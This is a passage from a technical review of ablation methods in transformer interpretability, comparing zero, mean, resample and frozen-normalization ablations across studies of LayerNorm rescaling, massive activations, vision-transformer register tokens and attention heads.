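The first term is the effect of rescaling everything the rest of the model wrote. It can be large even when $S$ barely changes, since the full logit is usually much larger than one head's contribution. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 (with the average over the vocabulary set to 0) and an experimenter zeroes a head whose direct effect is 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.31, because rescaling offsets 0.19 of the loss. If zeroing the head makes the stream 5% shorter, which Rushing and Nanda consider unsurprising for a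 last-layer head, rescaling offsets the whole loss and the logit stays at 10. If the stream shrinks by more than that, zeroing this helpful head raises the correct token's logit.

Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one last-layer head of Pythia-160M (L11H10 in their text, L11H0 in the plot title) sometimes raised the correct token's logit on inputs where the head had a positive direct effect. For another head in the same layer, L11H2, they took a million tokens of the model's training text and kept the 2% on which the head's direct effect was highest. The divisor fell from $S$ to $S'$, making $S/S'$ greater than 1, on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

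This order fits their explanation. When a head strongly favours the correct token, other components probably do too, and the head's output points the same way as the rest of the stream. Removing that output shortens the stream. A resampled output from an unrelated text is unlikely to point that way, but it still adds some length, while zero adds none.

The percentages describe a favourable case. Rushing and Nanda chose both heads because they show the effect well, and choosing tokens by direct effect favours those on which the head agrees with the rest of the model. Zeroing also doesn't always change the scale more than the other two ablations do. Among the last-layer heads of GPT-2 small, Rushing and Nanda show one for which it does and another for which all three change the scale by similar amounts.

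Their estimate of how much the scale matters overall also needs care. For each head in six models, they took the 2% of tokens with the highest direct effect, resampled the head, and divided the self-repair due to the final LayerNorm by the head's direct effect on that token. With each ratio capped between 0 and 100%, the average was around 30% in many layers. They sometimes call this figure a share of self-repair, but the denominator is the direct effect. When they averaged over all tokens without the cap, the ratios were meaningless, with some values in the thousands of percent, because the direct effect is often close to zero. They note that the cap makes the figure partly reflect how often the scale repairs more than the whole direct effect, and they advise treating it as a sign that the mechanism exists. The 30% also comes from resampling, so it isn't an estimate for zero ablation.

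Dividing by a smaller scale multiplies the gap between any two logits by the same factor, which makes the model more confident in whichever token is already ahead. This lowers the loss if that token is correct but raises it otherwise, so "repair" is a slightly misleading word for the effect.

### Freezing the scale

An experimenter can separate the effect of rescaling from the effect of removing the component by recording $S$ at every normalization step in the intact model, then reusing those values when running the ablated model. Researchers call this freezing LayerNorm. McGrath and colleagues froze the scale at the final normalization to make each layer's direct effect on the logits linear. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing LayerNorm during ablations. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* applies the same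 idea to methods that estimate ablation effects from gradients, because ordinary gradients include the compensation and so understate the component's importance.

In the four-coordinate example, freezing $S$ at 4.30 keeps the informative part at ±0.23 after the constant part is removed. The neuron that fired wrongly when the scale was recomputed no longer fires, so rescaling caused its entire response. But a neuron that reads the first coordinate still receives 0 instead of the 1.40 it always received before. The frozen run therefore separates rescaling from the ablation's other effects, which still include both deletion and spoofing.

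In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) froze the layer normalization scales to check whether self-repair in a well-studied circuit was only an effect of rescaling. In GPT-2 small, three "name-mover" heads help complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. When they zeroed all three, the logit gap between the right name and the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then ranked the model's other heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grew once the name-movers were gone. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1% of the time with recomputed scales and 98.3% of the time with frozen scales. With frozen scales, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, and the average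 growth of the non-backup heads dropped below zero.

So the backup heads do take over, and in this circuit rescaling mostly added a false signal that made unrelated heads look as if they had also become more important. Gong and colleagues also repeated the ranking with other replacement values, recomputing the scale each time. Zero scored lowest at 94.1%, against 97.4% for the mean, 96.1% for resampling and 96.3% for random values with a matching mean and spread. Zero with a frozen scale scored higher than all four, which suggests that rescaling caused much of zero's disadvantage here, though freezing might have improved the other scores too.

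Rescaling matters much less in some other experiments. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four instruction-tuned models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. When Ahmad and colleagues pushed these neurons towards their values on a matched statement with the opposite answer, other units changed to compensate, and renormalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This figure and Rushing and Nanda's 30% are shares of different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. One or two neurons also probably contribute less to the length of the residual stream than a whole attention head does.

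The intervention was also milder than zeroing often is. Ahmad and colleagues measure interventions on a scale where 1 is the neuron's own value, −1 is its value on the matched statement, and 0 is the midpoint. They point out that zero ablation has a different position on this scale for every prompt. For the quotation head, which writes 5 inside quotations and 6 outside, zero is at 11 for quoted text and −11 for unquoted text. Their finding that other units respond in proportion to the intervention holds only between −1 and 1.

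### What a frozen scale can distort

Freezing the divisor doesn't always reduce the damage. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed four coordinates with very large values at the input to every full-attention layer, once with the ordinary RMSNorm divisor and once with the divisor from just before the deletion. Such massive activations can make up most of the scale at a few tokens. The scores below are averages over four tests of extracting information from text and answering questions.

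| Model | Intact | Zeroed, ordinary scale | Zeroed, frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 28.9% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 47.1% | 28.9% | 22.3% |

Freezing the scale recovered part of the lost performance in the smaller model but reduced performance further in the larger one. The results also varied across the four tests. On one, zeroing with the ordinary scale slightly raised the larger model's score, from 43.8% to 46.1%, while zeroing with the frozen scale lowered it to 37.5%. Rescaling affects the outcome in both models but doesn't explain the whole drop in either.

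The result may be worse because a frozen scale produces vectors that normalization would never produce. In the four-coordinate example, the next layer receives (0, 0, 0.23, −0.23) when the scale is frozen. The root mean square of this vector is 0.16, whereas RMSNorm always produces 1 before it applies the learned factors. Freezing the scale keeps the informative part at its normal size but makes the vector far too short. Recomputing the scale restores the normal length but enlarges the informative part, so the input is off-distribution in both cases. Mean ablation avoids both problems in this example because it leaves the constant part in place.

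Freezing the scale also leaves the rest of the model free to respond to the ablation, so later heads can still attend to different positions. Olsson and colleagues controlled for this with pattern-preserving ablation, in which later heads reuse their attention weights from the intact run. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results from zeroing heads with and without this control. Changes in attention patterns therefore seem to have mattered little in those experiments, but they could matter more when later heads use the zeroed component to choose positions.

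### Models without LayerNorm

Another way to find out how normalization affects an ablation is to study a model without it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 small, which raised the loss by about 0.05 and lowered accuracy on a commonsense reasoning test by half a percentage point. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the divisor $S$ with a constant, its average over many tokens, in one LayerNorm at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement. Replacing all of them at once breaks the model beyond repair. On a filtered set of texts, the final models had losses between 0.03 and 0.10 higher than the best comparison model of the same size.

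In these models, zeroing one component can't change the size at which a layer reads the others. Baroni and colleagues used this to measure how much the final LayerNorm matters when a head's contribution goes missing. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream, which amounts to zero ablation limited to the head's direct path to the logits, and calculated the effect on the correct token's logit with a recomputed scale and with a frozen one. If $r$ is the final stream (centred) and $c$ the head's output, the two results differ by

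$$(r - c)\left(\frac{1}{S} - \frac{1}{S'}\right),$$

converted into logits. This is the rescaling of everything except the head. In GPT-2 small, the average size of this difference was 49% of the average size of the effect itself, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In a model that had the same amount of further training but kept its LayerNorm, it was 58%. In the model without LayerNorm it was 0%, as it has to be when the divisor is constant.

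This is broader evidence about zero ablation than the results for individual Pythia heads, because it covers every head in the model and isn't limited to tokens where a head had a large effect. But it measures only the size of the rescaling, not whether rescaling hid or exaggerated a head's contribution. It also covers only the last normalization step, so it leaves out changes in scale earlier in the network.

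Factors other than the scale also make ablation effects hard to predict. Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, without running the modified model. Baroni and colleagues found that it was no more accurate on the model without LayerNorm, although researchers had blamed LayerNorm for many of its errors. The remaining errors probably come from other nonlinear steps, such as softmax and the MLPs. Normalization may still blur comparisons between components. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) reports that small transformers for arithmetic show the same broad pattern of ablation effects with and without RMSNorm, but that the differences between components are clearer without it.

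Normalization-free models also show that a component can normally work by changing the scale. GPT-2 has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer. They have large output vectors but affect all logits about equally, and shifting every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities. They work through the final LayerNorm. When such a neuron writes more to the stream, $S$ rises, all the logits shrink towards their average, and the prediction becomes less confident. Baroni and colleagues replaced the three strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their average values, one at a time. Each replacement increased the loss of the original model, but the increase was smaller in the comparison model with further training and disappeared in the model without LayerNorm. Because these neurons change the prediction through the scale, an experimenter who zeroed one in the original model with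 the scale frozen would see almost no effect and might conclude that the neuron does nothing.

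## Experiments on near-constant activations: massive activations and register tokens

Nanda's head that writes 100 on every input was hypothetical, but trained transformers do contain very large activations that hardly change from one text to the next. If replacing such an activation with its mean leaves the model's performance unchanged but zeroing it ruins performance, the damage must come from removing the constant.

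### A few very large numbers

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single coordinate of the residual stream, at a single token, whose absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 residual stream values per layer, and at most four of them are massive. In one example, the four largest had absolute values of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2.

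In this model, massive activations occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In the larger LLaMA2-13B, they occur only at the first token. Mixtral-8x7B also has them at words such as "and" and "of". In both LLaMA models, they appear abruptly in the output of one early layer, stay nearly the same through the middle layers and shrink in the last few.

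In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) traced massive activations in Llama-3-8B to the second layer's MLP. A few neurons there respond extremely strongly to the start token, which marks the beginning of a text. The MLP adds the result to the residual stream, which carries it through the later layers.

Sun and colleagues measured how much these values vary over 100 long text sequences. The last column below is $|\mu|/\sigma$, the distance from zero to the mean in standard deviations.

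| Model | Activation | Mean ± standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Largest | 2556.8 ± 141.0 | 18.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Second largest | −1507.0 ± 83.0 | 18.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Median-sized | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 0.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Largest | −1277.5 ± 14.6 | 87.5 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Second largest | −787.8 ± 8.0 | 98.5 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Median-sized | −0.3 ± 0.6 | 0.5 |

By Chebyshev's inequality, a ratio of 18.1 means that at most about 0.3% of texts can give a value at least as far from the mean as zero is. For the largest activation in LLaMA2-13B, the bound is about 0.01%.

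### How a constant draws attention

Massive activations affect later layers mainly through normalization, which shrinks the token's other coordinates to nearly zero. Suppose a token in LLaMA2-7B has the two average values from the table, and its other 4,094 coordinates are all about 0.2 in size. The root mean square of this vector is about 46. RMSNorm (leaving out its learned factors) turns the two massive coordinates into 55 and −32 and the others into roughly 0.004. The next layer therefore receives almost the same vector whatever the token was. In the real model, Sun and colleagues found that the normalized vectors at these tokens had two prominent entries and very little else.

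A nearly constant vector gives nearly constant keys and values. In the layers after the massive activations appear, the attention scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while the keys of the massive tokens get slightly positive scores. Softmax therefore gives the massive tokens a large share of the attention. For example, if one token has a score of 1 and twenty others each have a score of −4, the first token gets 88% of the attention. Researchers call tokens that attract attention this way attention sinks.

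To see what the heads receive from these tokens, Sun and colleagues split the weighted average of the value vectors into two parts:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i v_i = \sum_{i \in C} \alpha_i v_i + \sum_{i \notin C} \alpha_i v_i,$$

where $C$ is the set of tokens with massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B the first part was almost identical at every position in a sentence and very similar across inputs. It works like a bias term, although the attention layers of this model have no such parameter. The first token is a convenient place to keep a constant because every later position can attend to it. Full stops and line breaks carry little meaning, so the model loses little by overwriting them.

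If this explanation is right, a model with a built-in place for the constant shouldn't need massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 in which every attention head had one extra learned key and one extra learned value, both independent of the text. It performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and had no massive activations.

The explanation doesn't hold for every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, confirmed that the extra keys and values shrink massive activations in GPT-2, but in a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters the largest activation was 1,512 with them and 1,416 without. They also trained a version of this model with a fixed squashing function in place of RMSNorm. Its largest activation was 47, yet attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. A model can therefore form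 attention sinks without massive activations and without normalization. The comparison between zero and the mean requires only that the activations are nearly constant, regardless of how the sinks arise.

### Zero and the mean in LLaMA 2

Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with either zeros or their average values over 100 sequences of other text. They did this once, in the output of the layer where the activations first appear (the second layer in LLaMA2-7B, the fourth in LLaMA2-13B), and let the rest of the model run as usual. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a value of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

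| Massive activations | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these tests, so the zeroed models did no better than chance. The infinite perplexity probably comes from numerical overflow, since Owen and colleagues got 8,115 when they repeated the experiment on the same model. Results on two other text collections followed the same pattern.

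LLaMA2-13B gives the cleaner result of the two models. In the 7B model, some of the massive activations are at the first full stop, so the position of the inserted constant still depends on the text. In the 13B model, they are always in the same two coordinates of the first token, so the replacement contains no information about the input. Zeroing them raises the loss by $\ln(5729/4.88) \approx 7.07$ nats per token. Setting them to their means changes the loss by about 0.002 nats or less, which is too small to see in the rounded perplexities.

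Replacing the activations with zero or with their mean deletes the same information, so the second figure is an upper limit on how much the deletion itself can harm the model's predictions. In Li and Janson's terms, nearly all of the 7.07 loss is spoofing. A researcher who had only the zero-ablation result might have concluded that these two numbers hold essential information about the text, but the model predicts just as well when the same two numbers are inserted for every text.

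Zeroing the massive values also undoes the normalization that kept the token constant. In the example with coordinates of 0.2, the root mean square falls from 46 to 0.2, so the next layer receives every other coordinate of that token more than 200 times larger. The token's key and value then depend on coordinates that normally have almost no influence on them. Sun and colleagues didn't hold the normalization scale fixed, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the damage comes from this enlargement and how much from the missing values.

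A control experiment zeroed an equal number of activations close to the median in size, and performance didn't drop. Inserting a few zeros into the residual stream is therefore not harmful in itself. But zeroing a median-sized activation changes it by only about 0.2, while zeroing one of the largest changes it by more than 1,000. The control therefore doesn't test whether an equally large change to other activations would also break the model.

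A better-matched control may not exist. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* reports a search for four other coordinates of the same token whose removal would change the vector by a similar amount. The search found no such set in any of the 4,096 cases examined in each of two models. The four largest other coordinates typically had a combined length of 7% of that of the massive coordinates in one model and 17% in the other.

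### The same test in other model families

Sun and colleagues tested zero against the mean in only two language models, both from the LLaMA 2 family. Owen and colleagues repeated the comparison on 18 models, one of which had no massive activations. They took the averages from one text collection and inserted them while testing on others, with separate averages for the first token and for later tokens. These are some of their results on WikiText, with a start token before each text:

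| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

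Of the 17 models with massive activations, six had a perplexity in the thousands or higher after zeroing, and in three others perplexity rose by a factor of 10 to 25. In the remaining eight, it rose by at most 11%.

Mean ablation had almost no effect in nearly every case. The clearest exceptions were Gemma 3 models tested without a start token. In Gemma-3-4B, mean ablation raised perplexity from 8.47 to 9.00, while zero ablation raised it to 267. In Gemma-3-12B, mean ablation raised perplexity from 14.35 to 14.91 and zero ablation raised it to 15.87, so the increase from mean ablation was more than a third of the small increase from zero ablation.

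Even without the comparison with the mean, the most extreme results show that lost information is not the whole explanation. A model that ignored the text and gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is about 33,000 for this Mistral model and 256,000 for Gemma-7B. With massive activations set to zero, both models have far higher perplexities because they confidently predict the wrong tokens and give extremely low probabilities to the ones that actually come next.

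Zeroing the massive activations in GPT-2 and OPT-6.7B makes almost no difference, even though they are by definition hundreds of times larger than typical values. In a trained model, as in the algebraic examples, moving an activation far from its normal value isn't enough to cause damage.

Owen and colleagues looked for a property that would predict which models break and found only a weak pattern. Zeroing tends to do more damage in models where the massive activations rise quickly in the first few layers, stay flat and fall quickly at the end, as in LLaMA-2-7B. In Falcon-2-11B, the massive activations rise in several steps at intermediate layers. Since the experimenters zeroed them only where they first appeared, the later steps may have restored much of the missing value. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but zeroing the same coordinates again after each step would.

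### Experiments with zero but no matching mean

Some studies of massive activations don't test whether zeroing does damage by removing a near-constant value or by removing information. For example, Oh and colleagues zeroed the input weights of the five neurons that respond most strongly to the start token, which forces those neurons to output 0 at every token. In Llama-3-8B, this affects about 0.0005% of the model's parameters. Perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.75 to 105 in that model and from 1.41 to 1,786 in Llama-3.1-405B. When they instead zeroed all the other neurons in the same layer, thousands in total, perplexity rose only to 10.15 and 2.47, respectively.

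Oh and colleagues conclude that pre-training concentrates on the weights of these five neurons. Their results fit a simpler explanation equally well, in which the five neurons supply a constant that later layers depend on, while the other neurons in that layer contribute less or have outputs that can be set to zero with little harm. Distinguishing the two explanations would require fixing the five neurons at their usual values for the start token and checking whether performance recovers. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that it would, at least for what these neurons add at that token.

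*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) also replaces activations with a mean, but a different mean from the one Sun and colleagues used. The models in this study alternate ordinary attention layers with linear attention layers, which summarize earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size. At the first token, massive activations peak just before each ordinary attention layer. In six models, zeroing the four largest coordinates at each of these points lowered the average score on ten tests from 51.6% to 29.4%. The size of the drop depended heavily on the task. Scores fell from 70.1% to 66.8% on a test of physical common sense, and from 45.4% to 15.3% on a test of finding facts in documents.

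For the two models in the earlier comparison of ordinary and frozen scales, the study also tried other replacements on the same four tests:

| Four coordinates of the first token | 340 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 28.9% | 47.1% |
| Largest four set to zero | 4.5% | 28.9% |
| Largest four set to the prompt's mean | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Four random others set to zero | 29.3% | 47.1% |

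Mean ablation does real damage here, and in the larger model it does more damage than zero ablation. But the mean is over all the tokens in the prompt, and only a few of them have massive values. If the first of 500 tokens has the value 2,000 in some coordinate and the others are near 0, the prompt's mean is about 4. Replacing 2,000 with 4 removes nearly as much of the constant as replacing it with zero. Sun and colleagues averaged over the same kind of token in different texts, which keeps the constant. The two results are therefore compatible, and they show why a report of mean ablation has to state which tokens the experimenter averaged over.

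### Register tokens in vision transformers

A second test, in vision transformers, involves whole tokens rather than single coordinates. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It usually adds a [CLS] token, which a classifier reads as a summary of the whole image. In large models, the tokens for some plain background patches end up storing information about the whole image, which makes them poor descriptions of their own location. To prevent this, developers add register tokens, a few extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image.

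Sun and colleagues found massive activations in a register token of a very large DINOv2 model, one of a family of vision transformers that learn from images without labels. In four sizes of DINOv2, they replaced every register at every layer with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test, changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. This suggested that registers work as stored constants, although they were originally meant to collect information about each image. Sun and colleagues didn't zero the registers for comparison.

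Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, made that comparison. They used DINOv2 with four registers and its successor DINOv3, which also has four, each in a small version (ViT-S, about 21 million parameters) and a larger one (ViT-B, about 86 million). After every layer they overwrote the registers in one of four ways:

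- with zero vectors;
- with that layer's average over 5,000 images;
- with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the real registers;
- with the registers of other images from the same batch, shuffled separately at each layer.

Parodi and colleagues kept each model's weights fixed and trained linear classifiers on its final output. They measured how well these classifiers identified the main object in an image (classification) and labeled the image's individual patches (segmentation). The table shows the results for the small models, with accuracy for classification and the average overlap between predicted and true regions for segmentation.

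| Registers | DINOv2 classification | DINOv2 segmentation | DINOv3 classification | DINOv3 segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 67.3% | 71.3% | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zero | 48.4% | 61.7% | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Mean | 67.0% | 71.6% | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Noise | 67.0% | 71.5% | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Shuffled | 67.8% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 78.6% |

Only replacement with zero substantially reduced performance. The larger DINOv3 model showed the same pattern. Its classification accuracy fell from 73.3% to 36.8% with zero but was 73.4% with each of the other three replacements. On a third task, finding matching patches in two versions of an image, performance also dropped only with zero.

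The shuffled condition gives the most direct evidence on whether the classifiers need image-specific information from the registers. It replaces the register values with real ones from other images, using a different image at each layer. If the classifiers needed that information, their performance should have dropped sharply. Replacing the values with their mean is a less direct test, because a constant may make a model switch to a backup, as in Chan and colleagues' dropout example.

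Parodi and colleagues also measured how much each replacement changed the attention weights, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of weights are identical. In the last layer of the small DINOv3 model, the divergence was 0.177 after zeroing and 0.001 after inserting the mean. For DINOv2, it was 0.144 and 0.005. The divergence starts at 0 in the first layer and grows with depth, which fits their view that a zeroed register disturbs one layer after another. In the intact small DINOv3 model, [CLS] gives 29% of its last-layer attention to the registers, so changing them can directly affect the output.

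To check whether the three harmless replacements had changed the model's internal state, Parodi and colleagues compared the patch vectors with those of the intact model by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. After the replacements, it was 0.95 to 0.96 in DINOv2 and 0.998 to 0.999 in DINOv3, against about 0.6 in both after zeroing. They take this as proof that the replacements changed the internal state. That is reasonable for DINOv2, but a similarity of 0.999 means hardly any change. In DINOv3, either the registers are almost the same for every image or the patches hardly respond to the differences. Neither possibility weakens the case against zero, since zeroing had by far its largest effect in DINOv3, where the replacements changed the patch vectors least.

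The registers do carry some information about the image. Parodi and colleagues could predict an image's class from single registers, so the registers aren't exactly constant. The classifiers on the final output don't need that information from the registers. This may not hold for other uses, such as adapting the model from a few examples or generating images, which Parodi and colleagues say they didn't test.

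Zeroing also isn't harmful for every token or every task. Zeroing four random patches lowered classification scores by about one point or less in the small models and by at most 2.3 points in the larger ones. Zeroing the registers of the small DINOv2 model lowered its score for recognizing two altered versions of the same image by only 0.6 points.

### When the mean is as bad as zero

The [CLS] token gives the opposite result from the registers. Replacing it with its mean lowers classification accuracy to 0.1%, the same as zeroing it or guessing among 1,000 classes. Parodi and colleagues conclude that the content of [CLS], unlike that of the registers, is specific to the image.

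The result is useful as a check that inserting a mean can reveal lost information, but the experiment's design guarantees it. The experimenters overwrote [CLS] after every layer, including the last, and the classifier takes [CLS] as its input. Because that vector is the same for every image, the classifier must give the same answer for every image. Any constant vector, including zero, would have produced the same score, because the lost information accounts for the entire drop.

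The effects of [CLS] on the patches are harder to interpret. In the small DINOv2 model without registers, zeroing [CLS] lowered segmentation from 70.8% to 33.7%. In the version with registers, segmentation fell only from 71.3% to 70.7%. Parodi and colleagues infer that registers protect the patches from depending on [CLS], but this inference relies on zeroing, which also gave misleading results about the registers. The patches in the model without registers may need the image information in [CLS], or they may only need a roughly typical [CLS] vector. Measuring segmentation with [CLS] set to its mean would help distinguish these explanations.

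### A constant that the model needs

The experiments with massive activations and registers show that zero ablation can have an enormous effect even when it removes almost no information specific to the input. The constant itself still matters. Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as biases that the model can't do without, and their results support both parts of that description, since the model needs the value to be present but it hardly matters which text the value came from.

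Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in Gemma-7B when they left out the start token. Even with nothing ablated, the model's perplexity on WikiText rose from 6.40 with the token to 311 million without it. This fits the idea that Gemma-7B relies on a fixed signal from the start of the text, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of massive activations, because leaving out the token changes other things too.

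Massive activations are also a poor guide to how most components behave. Sun and colleagues selected a handful of coordinates out of tens of thousands because they were extreme. For the median-sized coordinates in their measurements, zero is within one standard deviation of the mean, so it is an ordinary value there. The same holds in LLaMA2-7B for the coordinates they picked to represent the top 1% and top 10% by size. The average output of a whole head or MLP layer may still be far from zero along some direction.

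## Experiments that remove one head, neuron or small group

Massive activations and registers are extreme cases. Most researchers who use zero ablation remove an ordinary attention head, an MLP layer or a small set of neurons to find out which of these parts matter for a task. Published comparisons differ on how much the choice of zero changes the result.

### 156 components on one task

Li and Janson compared zero with other replacement values on indirect object identification, one of the most studied tasks in this kind of research. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should predict the name that has appeared only once, here John, and GPT-2 small usually does.

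The experiment ablated each of the model's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in turn. The loss was the KL divergence between the predictions of the ablated and intact models, which is 0 when both models assign the same probabilities to the possible next tokens. For counterfactual ablation, the matched prompt was the same text with different names.

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
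|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The third column is the strongest evidence against zero. For the median component, the best constant does 11.1% of the damage that zero does, even though both delete the same information. Li and Janson would therefore attribute about 89% of zero's score for that component to the inserted value, but they would also attribute about two thirds of the mean's score to it.

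Zero looks less unusual when the gaps are averaged. Its average gap is 44% higher than the mean's and only 4% higher than resampling's, and all three are more than eleven times the optimal constant's. Switching from zero to the mean would remove less than a third of zero's average gap and leave most of the excess over the optimal constant.

The two columns differ because a few components with large gaps can dominate an average. The median component probably matters little for choosing a name, so its zero-ablation score can be nine times too high and still be small. An error that small barely changes the average but can move the component far up a ranking.

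The last column compares each method's ranking of the components with the counterfactual ranking, and a rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are the same. Zero's ranking differs from the counterfactual one much more than the mean's or resampling's does. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the older methods when a suitable matched prompt exists, because most of the text stays the same and the inserted value conflicts less with the rest of the model. But it is an imperfect standard, because its average gap is more than eight times that of optimal ablation even though it deletes less information, so it probably causes some spoofing too. The correlations therefore show that zero is the outlier among these methods, but they don't measure its error.

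Li and Janson didn't zero anything at the start token, because a component's value there is the same for every prompt, and heads may attend to that token when nothing else in the text is relevant. Zeroing a head's output at every position could therefore produce larger gaps than these.

### What a mean over similar prompts keeps

Li and Janson calculated their means from 20,000 prompts of the same task, separately for each position. Every prompt in the task contains two names and repeats one of them. If a head writes a particular signal whenever a name is repeated, its output will be much the same on all of these prompts, so mean ablation leaves the signal in place, but zero ablation removes it. On ordinary text the signal would be present only some of the time, so it would count as information.

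The quotation head, for example, writes 5 inside quotations and 6 outside. If all the test prompts are quotations, the mean over those prompts is 5 and mean ablation changes nothing. Zeroing the head removes both its usual average of 5.5 and the −0.5 that marks the text as a quotation. Inserting 5.5, the average over ordinary text, would remove only the information. So when zero ablation does more damage than mean ablation over one task's prompts, some of the difference may be a real loss of information that is constant on those prompts.

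An unreviewed 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, Google's small language model, may be an example. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a residual stream vector as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. One feature activated when a recently seen word or phrase appeared a second time. Each test sequence contained two adjacent random tokens, a short gap, and then the first of the two tokens again. Zeroing one attention head in layer 12 lowered the feature's activation by 57%. Replacing the head's output with its mean over the same sequences raised the activation by 7%.

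The zero-ablation result suggests that the head drives the feature. The mean-ablation result seems to rule this out, but it may be misleading because every test sequence contained a repetition. If the head raises the feature by about the same amount whenever something is repeated, the mean includes that increase, and mean ablation leaves it in place. A mean taken over text without repetitions would give a better test.

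The 57% drop could also occur without later layers malfunctioning. The autoencoder read the residual stream at the end of the same layer, with only that layer's MLP in between, so the difference between zero and mean ablation may be the head's average contribution to the feature. The main result covers one head and one feature, and the effect sizes come from a single run. In the same experiment, ablating another head lowered a different feature by about 30%, whether the head's output was replaced with zero or with its mean.

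### Heads that matter for one task and heads that matter for all

Testing the ablated model on unrelated tasks can also reveal general damage. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* does this for groups of five heads. Its method zeroes many random sets of heads, measures accuracy each time, and uses sparse regression to estimate each head's contribution. This takes as few as 100 evaluations, compared with 1,024 to test every head of Llama-3.1-8B separately.

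Zeroing the five heads identified for GSM8K, a set of math word problems, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on those problems by 40.6 percentage points (standard deviation 6.8 over three runs). The average of four general tests fell by only 1.0 point. If five zero vectors were enough to disrupt later layers generally, the general scores should also have dropped sharply. The zeros could still be causing a narrower kind of spoofing, in which they disturb only the layers that handle numbers.

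Attention patterns, which don't depend on any replacement value, also support the view that some of these heads carry mathematical content. Two of the heads account for a drop of 35 points by themselves. Earlier research on arithmetic had identified the same two and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second.

Removing certain heads from the same model damages almost everything it does. Zeroing one head in the second layer lowered the average mathematics score by 81.3 points, the coding score by 63.4 and the general score by 37.9. On the word problems, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. On one coding test, it answered every question with the same function for checking prime numbers. The study calls such heads universal and suggests that they support functions needed for any coherent answer.

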